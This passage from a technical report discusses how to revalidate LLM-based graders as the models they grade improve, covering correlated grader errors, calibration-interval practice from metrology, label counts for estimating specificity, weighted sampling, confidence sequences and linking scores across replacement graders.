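This is the number of independent graders whose average error rate would be equally uncertain. The table gives results from Kohli and from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*.

| Panel | Study | Average error correlation | Effective size |
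|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families | Kohli | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small open models, two prompts each | Hossain and colleagues | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | Hossain and colleagues | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six frontier models and five small open ones | Hossain and colleagues | 0.19 | 3.8 |

When Kohli's nine graders all agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. They would have been right 99.99% of the time if their errors had been independent. The best single grader roughly matched or beat the whole panel on all three of Kohli's main datasets.

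The three frontier graders in the third row were each right 91% to 93% of the time. By these figures, when one of them misjudged a pair, another also misjudged it roughly 60% of the time, compared with about 8% if their errors were independent. Some of that overlap may come from wrong labels, which make every accurate grader appear to err on the same item. If 3% of the labels were wrong and the graders' real mistakes were independent, the measured correlation would still be about 0.3. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels hardly changed the correlation among the small open models, but those models were wrong more than a third of the time, so a few wrong labels mattered less.

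Frontier and small models shared few errors (correlation 0.07). A weak grader could therefore flag some outputs that a frontier panel wrongly agrees on, although it would raise many false alarms. A different kind of grader may not help. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors made by one specialized "decision model".

These studies measure errors that graders share with one another, and the graded model will make only some of the same errors. *Verification Mirage* provides the most direct evidence on errors shared by the grader and the graded model. It found that models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers.

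In *VoirDire*, Shin and Sala (2026) consider graders whose scores combine true quality with a surface trait such as polish. For a simple model where the two vary independently and to the same extent, they prove that even an unlimited number of scores can't show which is quality and which is the surface trait.

Their remedy is to rewrite answers so that only the trait changes, have the panel grade both versions, and give less weight to the part of the scores that changes. On five of six datasets with yes/no or preference labels, this was more accurate than every other method they tried for combining graders, by up to 5.3 percentage points. The graders were all small, and the researchers used labelled examples to choose the rewrites and settings. Rewriting also reveals only the traits somebody thinks to vary, which would rarely include a false theorem.

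Detecting a mistake that all the graders share requires information from outside the graders, such as an answer key, a formal proof check or an expert who knows the relevant theorem. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to find such mistakes. The sample that experts check should include outputs that every grader passed, because a sample of only disputed outputs would miss these mistakes.

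### The signs ranked

The ranking gives most weight to evidence that a sign goes with lost accuracy, then to cost and false alarms.

| Rank | Sign | Evidence | Cost | False alarms | Can it reveal shared blind spots? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lower sensitivity or specificity on one graded model | Direct | High: expert labels for each model, including enough wrong outputs | Few, if the sample is large and the experts are reliable | Yes, unless experts share them |
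| 2 | Lower agreement in a small expert audit | Direct, but can hide a fall in specificity | Moderate | Some, from chance and expert mistakes | Yes, unless experts share them |
| 3 | Rankings that contradict an answer key | Strong on the same outputs, weaker on different questions | Low if the test exists | Some, when the test measures another ability | Yes, where answers are checkable |
| 4 | More planted errors passed | Direct for the kinds planted | Moderate | Few, but many possible misses | Only those someone thinks to plant |
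| 5 | Verdicts that change with order | Strong for comparing graders, especially on pairs far apart in quality | Twice the grading | Many on similar answers | No |
| 6 | More disagreement among graders | Moderate for single items | One or more extra graders | Some, from strictness or vague criteria | Rarely |
| 7 | Outputs unlike the validation set | Mixed, and mostly from reward models | Low, but the best methods need access to the grader's internals | Many | No |
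| 8 | Low or erratic confidence | Mixed, and poor for slightly unfamiliar outputs | Almost none | Some, from ambiguous items | No |
| 9 | Scores bunched at the top | Weak | None | Many, from good outputs and lenient graders | No |

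## How often to validate again, and with how many labels

Expert audits give the best evidence that a grader has lost accuracy, but they are the most expensive, so developers have to decide when to run one and how many labels to collect. Laboratories make a similar decision about when to recalibrate their instruments.

### How laboratories set the interval

A single calibration gives only a one-time reference, according to *Good Measurement Practice for Assignment and Adjustment of Calibration Intervals* (2019) from NIST, the US standards agency. *Guidelines for the determination of calibration intervals of measuring instruments* (2007), from the international bodies for laboratory accreditation (ILAC) and legal metrology (OIML), describes several ways to decide when to calibrate again. The table summarizes four of them, with the guidelines' own ratings.

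| Method | How it works | Reliability | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staircase | Lengthen the interval if the error is well within the permitted limit (for example, below 80% of it), and shorten it if the error exceeds the limit | Medium | Low |
| Control chart | Plot results over time, calculate the drift, and derive the interval from it | High | High |
| Time in use | Count hours of use instead of months | Medium | Medium |
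| In-service check | Test a few critical properties often, even daily, and recalibrate fully if one fails | High | Low |

The guidelines advise against keeping a fixed calibration interval without reviewing it. In the 2022 edition, OIML adds that laboratories should calibrate new equipment more often to learn how it behaves.

Most of these methods assume that the instrument itself changes. A grader with fixed weights doesn't change, but its accuracy does because the outputs it grades change. Control charts are therefore a poor fit, and the 2022 edition calls them unsuitable for equipment that doesn't drift. A developer could plot accuracy against the graded models' capability instead of time, but would need to validate the grader on several models to see a trend. A new kind of model could then break the trend, as reasoning models did in *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*.

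Scheduling revalidation by time in use makes sense for a grader used as a training target, because every training step gives the model another chance to exploit the grader's mistakes. For a grader used only in evaluation, the number of outputs it has marked is irrelevant to when it needs revalidating.

The staircase could work if developers counted model releases instead of months. A grader that did well on one release would get a smaller audit on the next. But ILAC and OIML warn against letting intervals grow very long, because a laboratory that finds a fault late may have to withdraw many certificates, just as a leaderboard would have to withdraw rankings.

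In-service checks suit graders best. Experts would check the grader's marks on a small sample of each new model's outputs, and the developer would pay for a full validation only if the grader did badly. The sample has to come from the new model because regrading a fixed set of old outputs shows whether the grader has changed, but not whether it is accurate on the new model's outputs.

### What should trigger a new validation

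The *Policy on measurement traceability* (2024) from INAB, Ireland's accreditation body, requires laboratories to recalibrate equipment before its accuracy is likely to change in a way that matters for how they use it. For a grader, such a change is most predictable when there is a new model to grade.

A fixed schedule is a poor way to decide when to validate again. Meta's September 2024 reward model was about 15 points less accurate on the next month's data, so even a quarterly check would have caught the drop too late.

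A developer could instead revalidate after a set rise in capability, such as ten points on a test with an answer key. That rule would have missed the failure in Fiedler's experiment, because the two models were nearly equal in accuracy. Revalidating only when warning signs appear would take less work than either approach, but a grader that shares a model's blind spots may give no warning.

The case for checking the grader on every model is strongest for AI agents, whose runs can vary greatly in length. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of three graders that judged whether agents had completed tasks on websites. The graders recognized 84% to 88% of the successes in the shortest third of runs, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. An agent that takes more steps could therefore score lower than an equally successful one that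 takes fewer. Ameur and colleagues caution that length may not be the cause of the drop.

They also built a partly simulated benchmark of four agents. Correcting every agent's score with one set of error rates gave biases of up to 24.5 points and never recovered the true ranking in 250 repetitions. When experts audited a random sample of each agent's runs, the largest bias was below 0.3 points.

A sensible policy is to audit each new model before using its score to make a decision. Full validation is warranted if the audit goes badly, if the developer changes the questions, the grader or its prompt, or if a model solves problems in a new way. Organizers of a large leaderboard may be able to audit only the top entries, but they should add some lower-ranked ones at random. Otherwise they would miss any good model that the grader scores too low to reach the top.

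### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance is less specific. The most detailed recent advice is *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU. It advises outside evaluators to validate graders against human judgments on a "representative sample" and recommends periodic human review. It doesn't specify an interval, a minimum number of labels, or which models' outputs the sample should represent, so a sample from last year's models might seem to qualify.

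The Network also tells evaluators to use the same grader for every model they compare. That prevents differences between graders from affecting the comparison, but the comparison is still unfair if the grader is more accurate on some models than on others.

The document builds on a NIST draft of voluntary practices for automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which asked for comments on the draft by March 31, 2026, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* advises checking a grader's reliability for the specific task. A developer could follow that advice and still not recheck the grader when the models improve but the task stays the same.

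Benchmark maintainers have no common rule either, and outside the translation contest most rely on a single published validation.

### Thresholds from automated essay scoring

Testing companies have used computers to mark essays since long before language models, and they have more explicit standards. Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, proposed conditions for using automated scores in high-stakes tests:

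- The weighted kappa or correlation between automated and human scores should be at least 0.70.
- It should be no more than 0.10 below the figure for two human markers.
- The average automated and human scores should differ by no more than 0.15 standard deviations, or 0.10 within any subgroup of test takers.

The first two conditions work best together. In Ospanov and colleagues' study of olympiad proofs, two experts had a kappa of 0.76. The best grader in the comparison of prompts reached 0.66, which just met the second condition but failed the first. On *IMProofBench*, where the experts' kappa was 0.40, a grader with a kappa of 0.30 would meet the second condition.

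The third condition catches a grader that ranks work well but marks too generously. For AI evaluation, the natural subgroups are the graded models, since an average over all of them can hide leniency towards one.

A fixed kappa threshold becomes less suitable as the graded models improve. The grader in the running example has the same error rates on both models, but it just passes on the original (kappa 0.70) and fails on the stronger one (0.53). Developers would do better to set a minimum sensitivity and specificity on each model.

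Essay scoring also shows how much continuing work validation takes. Texas combines automated scoring with hand scoring, which the Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR Hybrid Scoring Study* covers. The Center for Assessment's *Balancing Skepticism and Utility in Machine Scoring* says automated scoring needs new training and validation for each test question, which testing budgets don't support well. *Principles of AI use in marking*, from England's exam regulator, Ofqual, gives a reason not to skip this step, warning that current AI systems' performance on new tasks is hard to predict and that their stated confidence may not match their accuracy.

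Essay scoring is a less useful guide to grading AI models that improve rapidly, because students' writing changes slowly from year to year. The change from human to AI authors, on which the grader in *BenGER* performed badly, may be a closer parallel.

### How many labels it takes to measure specificity

Suppose experts label 100 random outputs from a model that is right 90% of the time. About 10 will be wrong. If the grader correctly marks 5 of those as wrong, its measured specificity is 50%, with an exact 95% interval from about 19% to 81%. The grader might be nearly as good at catching errors as it was on the original model, or it might miss four in five.

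For an interval of ±w, the number of wrong outputs needed is approximately

wrong outputs = 1.96² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / w²

With a specificity of 0.50 and w = 0.10, this comes to 96 wrong outputs. Since only a tenth of the outputs are wrong, experts would have to label about 960 randomly chosen outputs to find that many. At half an hour each, that would take 480 hours. The table gives the number of randomly chosen outputs to label for models of different accuracy.

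| Share of outputs correct | Labels for ±20 points | Labels for ±10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48 | 192 |
| 90% | 240 | 960 |
| 95% | 480 | 1,920 |
| 99% | 2,400 | 9,600 |

These figures assume independent outputs, but related tasks provide less information. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good systems on 400 tasks, ten from each of 40 software repositories. Treating the tasks as independent produced false differences between systems in 18.8% of simulations. Accounting for the shared repositories cut this to 3.5%.

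Fewer labels are enough to detect a large fall in specificity. A random sample of 200 labeled outputs should include about 20 wrong ones, and the developer could order a full validation if the grader passes 8 or more of those. This rule gives a false alarm only 3% of the time if specificity is still 0.80, and detects a fall to 0.50 87% of the time. It would detect a fall to 0.70 only 23% of the time, so a good result doesn't rule out a moderate decline.

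How precisely a developer needs to measure the grader's error rates depends on how they use its verdicts. If a model is right 99% of the time, an unnoticed fall in specificity from 0.80 to 0.50 raises its corrected accuracy by only about 0.4 points. That error could be acceptable on a leaderboard, but the same fall would be unacceptable to a developer who relies on the grader to stop individual unsafe outputs, because the grader would now miss half of them.

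### How many labels it takes to measure the new model

Developers often want to know the new model's accuracy, and measuring that takes far fewer labels than measuring the grader's. If experts label 200 random outputs from a model that is right 90% of the time, their labels alone give its accuracy to within about 4 percentage points.

Lee and colleagues compared their correction with simply averaging the same number of expert labels, and found the correction more precise only for some combinations of error rates and model accuracy. In the running example, the plain average is more precise. With 200 new labels on the stronger model and unchanged error rates, its standard error is 2.1 points, compared with about 3.1 for the Rogan–Gladen correction.

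Prediction-powered inference uses the verdicts more efficiently, and Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, shows how to plan for a closely related method. Suppose the developer wants the precision that n* expert labels would give without a grader, and the grader marks N outputs. Rearranging Kim's variance formula gives the number of expert labels needed:

n = N(1 − ρ²) / (N/n* − ρ²)

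Here ρ² is the squared correlation between the grader's verdicts and expert labels. In Kim's example, ρ² is 0.70 and the grader marks 2,000 outputs, so 65 labels combined with the grader's verdicts are as good as 200 labels alone. A saving this large is impossible when the graded model is right more often than the grader, because the factor-two limit then applies.

The formula requires a value for ρ² before labelling starts, and the value from an old validation can be misleading. In the running example, ρ² was 0.495 on the original model, which suggests that 106 labels used with the grader would give the same precision as 200 labels alone. On the stronger model, the developer would need 142 labels if the grader's error rates are unchanged, or 178 if its specificity has fallen to 0.50. If the developer collects only 106, the interval will be wider than intended, but the estimate will still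 be unbiased because the labels come from the new model.

### Choosing which outputs to label

Targeted sampling can reduce the 960 labels needed to measure specificity. The grader's own verdict is the most convenient basis for choosing which outputs to label, because wrong outputs are usually more common among those it fails than among those it passes.

Suppose the stronger model writes 10,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are wrong, and the grader's specificity is 0.50. The grader passes 8,600 outputs and fails 1,400, with 500 wrong ones in each group. Experts label a tenth of the failed outputs and a twentieth of the passed ones.

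| | Outputs | Labelled | Wrong outputs found | Weight | Estimated wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader fails | 1,400 | 140 | 50 | 10 | 500 |
| Grader passes | 8,600 | 430 | 25 | 20 | 500 |

Each labelled output is weighted by the number of outputs it represents, which is one divided by its chance of selection. The estimated specificity is 500 out of 1,000, or 50%, with these weights, but would be 50 out of 75, or 67%, without them. Labelling only outputs the grader failed would inflate the estimate further, to 100%, because every error found would be one the grader had caught.

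This design needs 570 labels for an interval of about ±11 points, compared with about 790 for simple random sampling. Most of the uncertainty comes from the passed outputs, where grader errors are rare and each one carries a large weight. A second grader or an answer key could help find these errors. The developer could also choose questions that the new model gets right only half the time, which would yield 96 wrong outputs from about 192 labels. But the grader might do better or worse on other questions, so the result would apply only to the chosen ones.

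Targeting reduces the number of labels needed by less when the aim is to measure the new model's accuracy. The best allocation sends outputs to experts with probability proportional to √[m(1 − m)], where m is the predicted chance that an output is correct. An output with m = 50% would be about 3.6 times as likely to be sent as one with m = 98%. In Ameur and colleagues' simulations, uniform sampling had only about 8% more variance than the best allocation. Kim found that dividing outputs into two groups by how well the grader predicts human ratings cut the labels needed by at most 12.9%, and by barely 2% when the groups were moderately different.

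Kim, like Ameur and colleagues, requires the developer to know each output's chance of being selected, and that chance can never be zero. Letting experts pick whichever outputs look interesting doesn't meet these requirements, and weighting the outputs afterward can't correct the problem.

Measuring a separate error rate for each kind of output is also possible, but it takes many labels. Ameur and colleagues divided agents' runs into 48 kinds by length, task and use of tools. With 600 labels, only 21% of the new agents' runs were of a kind with at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures. With 4,800 labels, 80% were, but the estimated success rates were still off by an average of 7.7 points. Auditing a random 12% of the new agents' runs reduced the average error to about 2 points.

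### Checking results as the labels arrive

Labeling outputs in small batches and stopping as soon as the result looks clear makes ordinary confidence intervals unreliable, because each check is another chance for the interval to miss the true value. Ameur and colleagues simulated an audit, recalculating an ordinary 95% interval after each of 3,000 runs. The interval contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of simulations.

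The recommended method is a confidence sequence, a series of wider-than-usual intervals designed to all contain the true value, however often the developer checks the results. In 99.5% of simulations, they all did. The guarantee applies to one unchanged model on independently chosen tasks, so the developer has to start a new sequence when the model is updated. A simpler alternative is to fix the number of labels in advance and calculate the interval once.

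### Replacing a grader without losing old comparisons

If a grader fails when it is validated again, the developer may have to replace or retrain it. The new grader may be stricter or more lenient, in which case its scores can't be compared directly with the old ones. The Center for Assessment mentions simulation studies in which scores became less comparable over time, which may be a drawback of improving the scoring software.

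The usual solution is to grade a shared set of outputs with both graders and report the difference, but that difference may vary between graded models. Suppose the old grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 on both models in the running example, and a new grader has 0.95 and 0.90.

| | Original model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| True share correct | 50% | 90% |
| Old grader's pass rate | 55.0% | 83.0% |
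| New grader's pass rate | 52.5% | 86.5% |
| Shift | −2.5 points | +3.5 points |

The new grader is more accurate on both models, but it lowers the weaker model's score and raises the stronger model's. A developer who measured the shift only on the weaker model would expect the stronger model's score to fall too. The shared set therefore needs outputs from both weak and strong models, and developers need to report the shift for each.

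*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical model for this, developed at the AI Security Institute. It estimates how lenient each grader is, how good each graded model is, and whether a grader is especially lenient towards a particular model. If that last effect is clearly present, adjusting all the grader's scores by the same amount won't correct them. If human experts are among the graders, the same analysis can test whether the automated grader's leniency depends on the graded model. However, it compares average scores, so wrongly high and wrongly low marks can cancel out. Dubois and colleagues demonstrate the method only on simulated data.

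They also suggest deciding in advance which differences are too small to matter. One common limit is 0.18 on the log-odds scale, which is about 4.5 percentage points for pass rates near 50% and 1.6 points for those near 90%. Leading models often differ by two or three points, so a leaderboard may need a stricter limit.

If the developer has kept full logs of outputs and verdicts, as the Network advises, the new grader can mark all the old outputs again without any expert time. Regrading also suits retrained graders, since those in Singh and colleagues' experiments stayed within about three points of the original graders' accuracy on older models' answers.

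A shift in scores between graders doesn't show which grader is right. The shared set should therefore include outputs that experts have labelled, and the developer can reuse those labels for every later grader because the outputs don't change. Keeping the first grader running for as long as possible also helps. If each replacement adds an independent standard error of one point, linking scores through four replacements adds a standard error of two points, while comparing directly with the first grader adds only one.
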